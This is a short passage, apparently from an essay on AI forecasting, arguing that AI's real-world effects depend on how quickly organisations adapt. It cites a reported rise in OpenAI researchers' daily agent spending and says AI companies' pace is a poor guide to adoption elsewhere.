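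They also argue that the effects of AI will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. If so, we could forecast the real-work horizon correctly and still not know when those effects will come. AI companies, at least, are changing their habits quickly. According to EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September. Few other employers have such easy access to the models or so many staff who know how to use them, so AI companies' pace is a poor guide to how fast others will change.
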